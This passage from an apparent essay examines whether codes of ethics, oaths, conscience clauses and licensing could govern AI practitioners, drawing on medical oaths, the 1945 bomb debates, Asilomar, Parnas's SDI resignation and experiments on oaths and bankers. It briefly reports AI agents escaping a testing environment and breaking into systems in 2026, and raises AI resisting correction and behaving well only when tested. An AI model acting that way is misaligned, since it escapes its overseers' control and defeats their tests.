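| Calls on a deity | 11% | 18% | 7.7% |

The surveys covered different sets of schools and counted different wordings, so small changes mean little. For example, the last survey counted bans on intentional killing in general. The 18% figure for euthanasia bans in 2000 also depends heavily on 19 schools of osteopathic medicine that shared one oath. Only six of the other 122 schools, about 5%, had such a ban.

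Less divisive promises survived. In 2000, 91% of oaths protected patients' confidentiality and 87% promised loyalty to colleagues, teachers or the profession. Only 18% included a promise to do no harm. Yet Salud America!'s *FAQ Medical School Oath* (2022) quotes a later review that lists avoiding harm as one of only three elements that oaths still widely share. The two studies probably counted different phrases as a promise to avoid harm.

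In 2005, Cornell's medical school introduced a new oath, deliberately leaving out abortion and assisted suicide. Joseph Fins, who led the drafting committee, asked whether anyone would want to impose an oath that probably half the students could not agree to. Robert Orr, who had co-written the 1993 survey, complained that schools had watered the oath down to make it acceptable to more people, which is fair as a description because an oath that nearly everyone can take has to require less.

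But the figures for sexual misconduct show that an oath can omit a promise no one disputes. No faction of doctors defends sex with patients. Professional codes forbid it and licensing boards punish it, so little changes if a medical school leaves the promise out of its graduation oath. AI practitioners have no licensing board, so a duty that drafters leave out of an AI oath may not exist anywhere else.

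Doctors who want to make a stricter promise can take an additional oath. According to American Medical News, more than a thousand graduating students a year were taking a separate Christian Physicians' Oath, in which they rejected interventions that intentionally end the lives of the unborn or the terminally ill. Colleagues who disagreed with it didn't take part. AI societies could offer a similar optional oath to engineers worried about long-run risk.

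### How conscience clauses took over part of the work

The oath leaves out abortion, and legislatures have used conscience clauses to address whether a doctor who opposes it has to perform one. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets staff refuse to take part in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In the United States, the Church Amendment of 1973 stops institutions that receive certain federal health funds from punishing doctors for performing or refusing to perform a lawful abortion.

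An AI clause could likewise protect both a worried engineer who refused to train a more capable model and a hopeful engineer whose cautious new employer objected to their having done such work in an earlier job.

Deciding who counts as taking part would be harder. Two senior midwives in Glasgow objected to supervising staff who were involved in abortions, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them because the Abortion Act's right to refuse covered only hands-on participation. In an AI company, it isn't obvious whose work is hands-on, since one engineer may clean the data for a training run, another may write the code that spreads the run over thousands of chips, and a third may start it.

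Medical oaths also differ on conscience. In the 2014–15 survey, 28.7% of schools had students promise always to obey their conscience, while 24.7% made conscience subject to government or institutional rules or to patients' preferences. The disagreement about abortion had become a disagreement about when a doctor may refuse on grounds of conscience.

The comparison with medicine fails most clearly on what a refusal can achieve. A doctor who won't perform an abortion generally knows that a colleague will. The conscience clause lets the doctor avoid taking part, but its purpose isn't to prevent abortions. A worried AI engineer mainly wants to prevent the dangerous training run, and would die with everyone else if a colleague ran it and the worst happened.

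Medical conscience clauses also make exceptions to existing law, such as the statutes that define which abortions are legal. Few legislatures have decided which AI systems a company may train. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has pointed out that AI developers also have no equivalent of the patient, whose welfare doctors on both sides of the abortion debate agree to serve.

### The physicists who disagreed about the bomb

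In the *Franck Report* (June 1945), a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They did not claim authority on national or international policy, but they thought they had a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger that the rest of mankind was unaware of.

The committee members' case against rushing to use the bomb didn't depend on predicting whether nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would destroy the trust they needed. If an arms race was inevitable, an attack would start it earlier and shorten America's head start. If agreement was possible, the members suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If a race was inevitable, they thought it might be better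 to put off even a demonstration. They admitted, though, that without an early demonstration, the research that would make use of the delay might not get enough support. People drafting an AI code could look for duties in the same way, by asking what engineers who disagree would each want if the other's forecast turned out to be right.

On June 16, four senior physicists gave the government the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that their fellow scientists' opinions were "not unanimous" and said they themselves saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They too said they had no special competence in political, social or military problems. The government's Interim Committee sided with them on June 21, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

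Both groups were open about the limits of their expertise, but this didn't bring them closer to agreement. Requiring members to state those limits would help the public judge what they say about AI, but it would not determine what members should recommend.

That July the chemist Farrington Daniels polled 150 of the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, offered five options:

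- 15% wanted whatever military use would bring a prompt surrender at the lowest human cost to American forces;
- 46% wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" and then a new chance to surrender before full use;
- 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States, with Japanese representatives present, before any full use;
- 11% wanted a public demonstration but no military use;
- 2% wanted to keep the weapon secret and not use it in the war.

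The poll result depends on what "military demonstration" means. If it means bombing a Japanese target, 61% of respondents were willing to begin by attacking Japan, but if it means a harmless display, 83% wanted to begin with one. A professional society that asked its members whether they supported "responsible scaling" of AI could get an equally large majority whose meaning is just as unclear.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He left for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. In *Rotblat Account*, he asked why others with the same motive had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought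 that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb depended on a fact he could check, so it was fairly clear when he should leave. An AI engineer who stays only because a careless rival might build superintelligence first could also name the fact that would remove this reason. But Germany was a single rival that could drop out, whereas the engineer can nearly always point to another AI company.

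Rotblat's departure also had little chance of influencing his colleagues. Security officers had compiled a false dossier accusing him of spying. They conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A code that lets engineers refuse work would do more good if it also stopped employers from hiding why they refused.

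The physicists of 1945 broadly agreed about what the bomb could do to a city and disagreed mainly about politics and strategy. AI practitioners also disagree about the technology, so a duty that suits their competing forecasts is harder to find. The bomb also belonged to a government at war, whose scientists could only advise on its use. Staff at an AI company have more power because they can take their skills to a competitor or withhold them entirely.

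### Why scientists never adopted a general oath

In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed a modern Hippocratic oath for science students. They would owe their first loyalty to mankind, ahead of teachers and colleagues, and would try to foresee and guard against misuse of their results. Rotblat called for a similar oath when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He argued in Physics World that scientists' role towards humanity had become somewhat like a doctor's towards a patient.

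Student Pugwash USA wrote a pledge that thousands of young scientists signed. They promised to think about the ethics of their work and never to apply their training to purposes "intended to harm" people or the environment. In 2001, however, a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science decided that an oath was neither practical nor useful. Its chairman, Lester Crawford, cited "tepid interest" among scientists, as Farrar reported in Times Higher Education.

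Siafakas suggests that such oaths may have failed because they came after nuclear weapons, when nobody could stop the arms race. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rotblat also wanted the pledge for human cloning and genetically modified food, which were still fairly new in 2001.

Some scientists distrusted oaths in general. Irving Lerch, an official of the American Physical Society, recalled the loyalty oaths of the 1950s, which aimed to rid American universities of socialists. He added that work one group considers socially constructive may look like exploitation to another. The biologist Lewis Wolpert objected that nobody can foresee what basic research will lead to. Biologists in the 1960s cloned frogs incidentally, while moving nuclei between frog cells to learn whether genes switch off permanently as an embryo develops.

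Wolpert also thought that the pledge would keep every scientist out of defence work. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western physicists for refusing to build the bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. But the pledge is narrower than he thought, because it rules out purposes "intended to harm", and a weapons designer may intend only to deter an attack. On that reading, though, Rotblat could have signed the pledge and still joined the Manhattan Project.

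A more precise pledge, in a collection at UC Davis, commits signers never to take part in designing, testing or producing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. What it forbids is clear, but no physicist at a weapons laboratory could sign it. Scientists never found wording that was both clear enough to guide them and acceptable to both sides.

Wolpert's point about unpredictability applies less to AI companies. An engineer training a large model knows roughly how the company plans to use it, while a biologist studying frog embryos doesn't know how the research will be used. But a promise not to cause harm intentionally would not cover the accidental catastrophe that some engineers fear.

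### Matching precautions to the hazard

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The plan alarmed colleagues, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on several kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017.

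The participants did not agree on how dangerous the work was. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it. The conference concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk, and Berg and his fellow organisers published this conclusion that year. For minimal risks, ordinary laboratory hygiene was enough. Moderate risks required gloves, safety cabinets and low air pressure to keep microbes from drifting out. High risks required air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. The scientists also planned to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few experiments, such as copying the genes for potent toxins.

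Biologists could accept this scheme without agreeing on how likely an accident was. Suppose a confident biologist puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million for one experiment and 1 in a million for another, while a nervous colleague says 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Their estimates for each experiment differ by a factor of 10,000, but they agree that the second is ten times as risky as the first and needs stricter containment. They still have to negotiate how strict the whole scheme should be.

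The biologists made agreement easier by starting cautiously and leaving room for revision. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as experiments did not reveal the feared hazards. The agreement also relied on the organisers keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

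AI practitioners could rank projects in a similar way. Most would probably agree that an agent with internet access and the ability to copy itself needs more precautions than a model that sorts photographs. But weakened bacteria don't look for a way out of the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026. Thousands of safe experiments with *E. coli* are a good guide to the next one, while a thousand safe models may be a poor guide to a much more capable one. The National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules, but the largest AI companies pay for their own research.

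The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 show that institutions in rival countries can work together on a voluntary text. Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed the guidelines from an earlier paper by China and Pakistan. The three institutions kept in close touch with the American and Chinese foreign ministries and consulted about 20 international experts at two online workshops, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*.

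The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines cover ten areas that a country or institution can use in writing its own code, including laws, research management, training, publication and international cooperation. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct* (2021), China and Pakistan encouraged everyone to adopt the guidelines voluntarily and adapt them as appropriate. This flexibility makes them easy to accept, but it also lets a laboratory follow the training advice and ignore the rest.

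Even voluntary guidelines can be hard for countries to agree on. In 2022, Johns Hopkins urged members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse a set of voluntary guidelines (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security Experts Attend Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, 2022). According to CBW Events, countries were still discussing how to refer to the guidelines in 2026, when the United States proposed a deletion.

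Chinese and American institutions could presumably write similar guidelines for AI. The biologists had an advantage, however, because a treaty had banned biological weapons decades earlier. They only had to agree on how to keep research from contributing to weapons their governments had already renounced. No treaty forbids superintelligence, and many AI practitioners want to build it.

### What software engineers could know about missile defence

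In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, widely known as Star Wars, was meant to detect and shoot down Soviet missiles and tell warheads from decoys, with computers controlling the battle. Its office recruited nine scientists at $1,000 a day to advise on the computing. One of them, David Parnas, resigned on June 28, 1985, after attending the first meeting.

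Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, wrote that these conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments" and that they came from more than 20 years of research on software engineering. The central argument runs as follows:

1. The programmers could not know in advance how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, or which of their own computers would survive an attack.
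2. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a real war.
3. The war would be over too quickly for anyone to find and fix errors during it.
4. Large programs become reliable only through realistic testing and repair.
5. Nobody could therefore be confident that the system would work.

Parnas also explained why engineers can't use calculations to make up for the lack of tests. A slightly heavier load on a bridge normally causes slightly more strain, so engineers can infer a lot about intermediate loads from a few measurements. But a program can work for one input and fail completely for a nearly identical one, and it has too many possible states to check them all.

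Parnas's conclusion was about how confident anyone could be that the missile shield would work. He did not have to show that it would fail, or say whether a working shield would make war less likely. A supporter of nuclear deterrence and a pacifist could both accept his argument and test it against what they knew about software.

Other experts disputed the claim that reliable missile-defence software was impossible. James Offutt, an official in the missile-defence office, said that current programming techniques probably would not be reliable enough, but that the programme existed to find better ones and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). *Statement on SDI* (1985), an unsigned draft probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, accused the critics of wishful thinking. Its author suspected them of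 using computer science to support positions they held for other reasons, and argued that software had caused far fewer failures than hardware in the space programme, but admitted that some of the evidence came only from newspapers.

In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said that missile-defence research would encourage other countries to build more nuclear weapons, and refused to work on nuclear weapons for any country. These views on nuclear policy don't weaken the earlier argument, because readers can check its steps without trusting Parnas's motives. Parnas had expected to lose all military contracts after speaking out but did not.

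The resignation gave Parnas a platform, including an appearance before Congress that December, but it did not stop the programme. That same month *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*, by a panel of experts called the Eastport Study Group, recommended a research programme on the battle-management problem. The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, though cost and the end of the Cold War had much to do with that.

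Under the software engineering code that Davis helped write, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. This duty fits Parnas's argument well. A similar clause for AI would let the worried engineer decline to certify a system without predicting that it will kill anyone. The engineer might say that no available test can show whether people could still correct the system once it was able to resist them, and the hopeful engineer could answer by producing such a test.

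Parnas's case against a missile shield was easier to make than a similar case against AI, because the shield had a definite job and would have had to do it almost perfectly in its first real battle. People use AI systems every day, find many of their faults and repair them, so his argument doesn't apply to ordinary errors. It applies better to a loss of control, where the first serious failure might leave nobody able to make repairs.

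Doubt was also a stronger argument in Parnas's case. A shield that nobody trusts can't make nuclear weapons obsolete, so showing that nobody could have confidence in it was nearly enough to defeat Reagan's aim. An AI system can be useful and profitable even if nobody can show that it will stay under control. To stop its release, the worried engineer would also have to persuade colleagues that the burden of proof lies with the people who want to build it.

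## Whether codes, oaths and licences change what practitioners do

A duty not to approve untested software protects nobody if engineers would have behaved the same way without it. If codes don't affect conduct, their provisions on long-run risk matter very little.

### What happened when developers read the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each dilemma, participants in both groups chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

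Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars' software detected inspections and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't. This is discouraging for anyone drafting an AI code, because a rule against cheating on safety tests would be one of its least controversial clauses.

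With only about 50 professionals in each group, though, the experiment would usually miss an effect of ten percentage points. The comparison group had also just read that their employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what ACM's text added to a general reminder to be ethical.

More importantly, participants in McNamara and colleagues' experiment answered alone, about an imaginary company. Luegenbiehl and Davis think a code works mainly by giving engineers reason to expect that if they refuse to do something, their colleagues will too. The experiment therefore tested whether a code guides people who read it once, but not whether it helps a team stand up to a manager.

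The students' answers suggest that examples of real failures might work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with, so remembering the scandal may not have changed their answers. Still, an AI code could easily include a short account of a real failure, such as the Hugging Face break-in, beside each clause.

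McNamara and colleagues list several studies in other fields in which people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect. One earlier study of computing staff found that codes did little to stop them from misusing their employers' systems, and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. Saying that someone else would do the work anyway is one way to deny responsibility.

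Enforcement may explain some of the disagreement. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. A company that enforces its code probably differs from its competitors in other ways, such as whom it promotes, so enforcement may not explain the whole effect. Vagueness is another likely reason for weak results. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, cites research showing that codes often lack guidance people can act on, which lets companies use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing much.

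### Which oaths made people more honest

The best evidence on the wording of oaths comes from a tax game. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned a little money from a sorting task, reported their own earnings and paid 35% tax on what they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross, and people who under-reported kept the tax they avoided. Each participant was randomly assigned one of 21 honesty oaths or no oath.

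On average, people reported 82.3% of their earnings without an oath and 86.2% with one. Ten of the 21 oaths produced statistically significant improvements of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table shows the results for five of them.

| What participants promised | Average share of earnings reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
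| The same, swearing upon their honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| The same, after acknowledging that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To be honest when reporting their final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

The most effective oath named the exact act. More solemn-sounding appeals to honour, trust, empathy and good character achieved very little. This ranking is tentative, because no wording beat the plain oath by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. It is still discouraging for most AI oaths, because promises to make AI beneficial or to work with optimism and caution are much more like the appeals to character than like a promise about one number on one form. Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, draws the same contrast in the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax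 evasion*, between a declaration about the income on a tax return and a general promise to accept the principles of ethical conduct.

Timing and effort also seemed to matter a little. People who took an oath just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task. With the most effective oath, people who had to retype the words reported 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for those who only ticked a box. An AI company could easily copy this. Before a release, the responsible engineer would type out a sentence stating that the report includes every result of the specified safety tests, and then submit the report. That would probably do more for honesty than an oath taken at graduation ten years earlier, though the experiment did not test oaths taken that far in advance.

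The game was much easier than the engineers' situation in two respects. The average participant owed about 24p in tax, whereas an employee who speaks up at an AI company may have millions of dollars at stake. Participants also knew exactly what they had earned. An engineer likewise knows whether a model failed a test, so an honesty oath could plausibly improve the reporting of failures. But it can't help her judge whether the whole project is too dangerous, because an honest person can still overestimate or underestimate the danger.

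Earlier research supports a modest effect. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 results on oaths, pledges and honour codes, which found an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. It also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Correcting for that could cut the effect to 0.14.

### The oath that every Dutch banker has to take

The Dutch bankers' oath is much closer to a compulsory AI oath. Senior executives at Dutch financial institutions have had to swear an oath of integrity since 2013, and every bank employee has had to since 2015. They promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre when weighing them against those of shareholders, staff and society. A disciplinary body can bar offenders from banking for a time, and the names of those it punishes stay for three years in a register that banks can consult,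 according to the banking association NVB's *Tussen eed en tucht* (2021). This makes the oath a little like a licence, since people who won't swear it can't work in a bank and people who break it may have to leave.

In a 2012 union survey that NVB cites, 85% of the bankers who responded saw no point in an oath. Loonen and Rutgers (2016), in *Swearing to be a Good Banker*, noted that the government had no empirical study suggesting that the oath would work. That year Dutch researchers found that two-thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it, according to Dutch News' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). The finance minister replied that people who broke it would face disciplinary proceedings and could look for another job. A compulsory AI oath might meet the same indifference, especially if it included a statement about catastrophe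 that half of those swearing it considered false.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, studied bankers' behaviour rather than their feelings about an oath. They sent trained actors posing as customers to 201 bank branches. Each actor claimed to want an €8,000 car and to have €12,000 in savings with no particular plans for it. A good adviser would have told them to use the savings, since a loan would cost them interest and fees, but the bank would gain from a loan.

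In the ordinary version of the visit, 31 of 67 advisers (46.3%) recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. When the customer began by saying they had heard of the banker's oath and asking what it was for, only 20 of 67 (29.9%) did so. When the customer instead asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, 24 of 67 did so, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the ordinary version.

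Every adviser had already sworn the oath, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved if it had never existed. Almost half of them still put the bank first, even though the oath was backed by a threat of discipline, and a single question made a substantial difference. Weitzel and Kirchler suggest that mentioning the oath did more than draw attention to customers' interests. They may be right, but the results for the two kinds of reminder differed by only four advisers, so a friendly question about clients may work nearly as well.

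Someone has to ask the question, however, and the people an AI system might harm rarely meet its engineers, whereas a bank customer sits across the desk from the adviser. An outside evaluator could take the customer's place at a release meeting and ask each person there which duty they thought applied to the decision. Drafters should also test such methods before relying on them, because experts are poor at predicting how well they work. Dutch regulators and policy staff expected the reminders to work better than they did, and none of the groups that forecast the tax experiment picked the most effective oath.

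### Objections to codes as such

The philosopher John Ladd thought the search for a professional code of ethics was confused from the start. In an essay that computer ethicists reprinted in 1985, he argued that ethics consists of open-ended reflection and argument, so no profession can settle an ethical question by agreement or decree. Attaching penalties to a profession's principles, he thought, turns them into something like law. On this view, if training a superintelligence is wrong, a vote by AAAI's members can't change that.

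Ladd's argument is strong against a clause that claims to settle whether anyone should build superintelligence, but weaker against a rule that members must report failed tests to a named safety officer. Which officer to tell, like which side of the road to drive on, has no correct answer until people choose one. A vote can create such a convention, and engineers can then rely on each other to follow it.

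Ladd is also right that members may obey a rule without thinking about its purpose. Mittelstadt cites his essay, among other work, when observing that people often follow the letter of a code rather than its spirit, or treat it as a checklist. An engineer whose ethics code requires a test for deception could comply by choosing a test that the model is sure to pass.

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that principles have worked tolerably well in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

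Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a legal duty to act in their patients' interests. AI developers work mostly for companies, whose main duty is to shareholders, so decisions about ethics become a contest between public and private interests. The two engineers' disagreement is a further difficulty, because they would define success differently even if nobody were paying them.

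Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and has often revised its standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI had no comparable turning point when Mittelstadt wrote. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 could become one, since they were serious and people survived to learn from them.

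Hospitals use ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies to turn a principle into a decision about a patient. AI developers have no tested way of doing the same for a principle like "fairness". Even if everyone accepts the principle, each more specific rule derived from it needs its own justification. Promises to keep AI "governable" or "under human control" have the same problem.

A negligent doctor can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim, but AI practitioners are not licensed. Since 2019, laws in California and the EU have made AI companies more accountable, but have done little to change this for individual engineers.

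These differences explain well why lofty principles have achieved so little, but they are a much weaker argument against narrow rules of conduct. Two engineers with opposite aims and no shared history can still agree on whether someone deleted a test result. The lack of accountability weakens even clear rules, though, because a member who breaks one has so little to lose.

Some experts D'Agostino interviewed for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022 were more dismissive of oaths. John Nosta, who advised Google Health, called an oath more of a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution, and suggested learning from how people manage fire, through legislation and insurance. Insurance could not cover human extinction, although his advice is sensible for most accidents. Insurers can price fire cover because houses burn down every year, but they have no past human extinctions to price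 from, and nobody would be left to collect on a policy. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research and warned against simplistic solutions.

Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental professor and visiting researcher at Google, saw AI's differences from medicine as a reason for an oath. AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most, so she thought an oath would at least make the community's expectations explicit, though it would be hard to implement. Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, an AI researcher at Yale, called an oath a necessity. Neither they nor the sceptics offered evidence on whether an oath would change anyone's conduct.

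The supporters also disagreed about how many oaths there should be. Siafakas wanted a single universal oath, to make AI scientists' values more alike. The venture capitalist Spiros Margaris thought nobody could define the ultimate oath and would let people write as many as they liked. Margaris's approach suits a field that is divided over catastrophic risk, but the public would learn less from hearing that an engineer had "taken the AI oath" if they didn't know which one.

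### Sharma's case for licensing

Sharma agrees that goodwill is not enough and would give the profession power over its members. Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict their outcomes. Teams built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. One review examined 62 tools that read chest scans and found none fit for clinical use. Researchers had made basic errors in training and testing them, yet some hospitals were already using such tools on patients.

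Under Sharma's proposal, engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. The system would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers would complete some standardised training and demonstrate competence before they could practise.
2. The profession would develop technical and ethical standards for each area of use, such as medicine, and following them would be mandatory.
3. An engineer whose work fell below the standard of care could face a malpractice claim or lose the right to practise.
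4. An engineer who had followed the profession's customary practice could use that as a defence.

Legal protection for engineers matters as much as the threat to their careers. An engineer who agreed to a manager's request to skip a hospital test would risk their career and give up that protection. In her October 2026 interview with Gosier, Sharma described a self-regulating association that would set standards, investigate complaints, and discipline and protect its members. That protection would help engineers dissent without resigning, as she hoped they could.

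The law professor Bryan Choi has considered malpractice standards for software engineers but doubts that they suit AI engineers, because the field is new and hasn't agreed on its standards. Sharma replies that this is why AI needs a profession, which would draw out engineers' existing expertise and good intentions and force the field to mature.

That reply is convincing for the COVID tools, because competent engineers already knew how to avoid basic testing errors and a professional body could have written down what they knew. There is much less unwritten agreement about long-run risk for such a body to record, beyond rules such as not falsifying a test for dangerous abilities.

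Malpractice law also works badly against the worst outcomes, because a victim has to survive and sue, and a court has to still exist to hear the case. Claims over smaller failures could still make engineers more careful, and some of that care might reduce larger risks. Customary practice could also be a poor standard of care, as the rarity of outside checks in alignment research suggests.

Sharma said in October that licensing would first require an environment in which engineers could meet, interact freely and share information and skills. That environment looks harder to create after OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute that, by their account, involved what they had told outside organisations. Sharma also thought it important to slow AI development, but expected the United States to do so only if rival countries agreed. Licensing American engineers would not bring about that agreement,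 so even Sharma, the leading advocate of licensing, does not offer it as a way to stop an AI race between countries.

ACM's governing council rejected licensing for software engineers in 1999 because it thought the field was not mature enough. It worried that a licence would give the public false assurance of competence and exclude many well-qualified people. The later failure of the American exam gives that judgement some support. A licence for AI engineers could mislead the public even more, because people might take it to mean that an engineer's model was safe, when the exam would show only that the engineer knew the accepted methods of testing one.

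Sharma's article also addresses professional protectionism, the tendency of a licensed group to serve itself. Existing members earn more when fewer people can enter the field. They could require expensive courses that shut out self-taught programmers, or staff the licensing board with employees of large companies who define good practice as whatever their employers already do. If practitioners are divided over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, the majority could also use the exam to exclude the minority. A board of worried engineers might ask candidates to explain why superintelligence is dangerous and fail those who disagree, and an optimistic board could do the reverse. Testing only whether candidates can run and report an evaluation would make this harder.

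None of the experiments on the ACM code, the tax game or Dutch bankers tested a licence. The bankers are the nearest case, since they risk exclusion from their industry, and many still gave self-serving advice. But bad advice given in person leaves little evidence, and it took undercover customers to discover how common it was. AI tests, by contrast, usually leave logs. The threat of losing a licence would deter engineers more than bankers if a licensing board had the right to see those logs, and perhaps no more if it had to wait for complaints.

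### Whether individuals are the right target

A rule for engineers may address the wrong people, even if it is well enforced. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked its 272 experts, between September and November 2025, to rate from 1 to 5 how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each of 24 risks. Companies that develop general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

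The experts did not rate individual employees, so the results can't show whether they would have held an engineer more or less responsible than her employer. The survey also combined three things under responsibility: whether an actor ought to address a risk, whether it is able to, and how much it contributes to the harm. These can easily differ for one engineer, who may contribute directly to a dangerous model and have a strong duty to object, but have almost no power to stop it. More surveys wouldn't resolve this, since the researchers think disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

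The researchers still see a good case for regulating companies, because developers are under competitive pressure not to slow down. An ethics code for staff wouldn't relieve that pressure. Mittelstadt adds that professional ethics can conveniently direct attention to unethical individuals and away from business models. A company could have its engineers swear an oath and then blame one of them if something went wrong.

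Rules for companies still depend on individuals. A regulator who requires a safety test will usually learn the result from a report that employees wrote, which is reliable only if they are honest. Volkswagen engineers objected to management about the cheating software, which was illegal throughout, but did not tell the authorities. An individual duty to report, with protection for those who did, could have helped regulators enforce the law sooner.

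Mittelstadt suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems first, such as those who build facial recognition for the police. For the most capable models, it might be enough to license only the people who approve a training run or a release. This would avoid having to decide whether a hospital analyst belongs to the AI profession. It would also put the duty on people with the authority to stop the work, as the Dutch did when they made senior executives take the oath first. Each approver would personally declare that the specified tests had taken place and the report was complete. The tax experiment suggests that the declaration should name the act precisely and that approvers should make it at the last moment.

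The drawback is that a company could appoint an approver who never asks awkward questions. Engineers below the approver would still need a duty to report false declarations to someone outside the company, and a safe way to do so.

### What each instrument could enforce

An inspector can find out whether an engineer ran a test, when she ran it and whom she told, but can't check what she believes about extinction. The table shows what each instrument could plausibly enforce if its drafters limited it to acts like these.

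| Instrument | An act it could require | How a breach might come to light | What the offender risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | Report a failed test to a named person | A colleague complains to the society | Expulsion and loss of reputation |
| Oath | Declare, before a release, that the test report is complete | Someone compares the declaration with the logs | Mostly reputation, unless a law or contract adds a penalty |
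| Licence | Follow the mandatory standards for testing and record-keeping | The licensing board inspects records or investigates a complaint | The right to do the work |
| Law | Have the company test its models, keep the records and stop after a specified failure | A regulator inspects the company or hears from an employee | Fines or an order to stop, mainly for the company |

An inspector can learn from a log that a test took place, but may not learn whether anyone tried hard to make the model fail. If the engineer chose an easy version of the test, the record may still be perfect. It would help to have another team repeat the test with a method the first team didn't choose, and an inspector could check that this was done. Even then, neither team could rule out that the AI behaves well only during tests.

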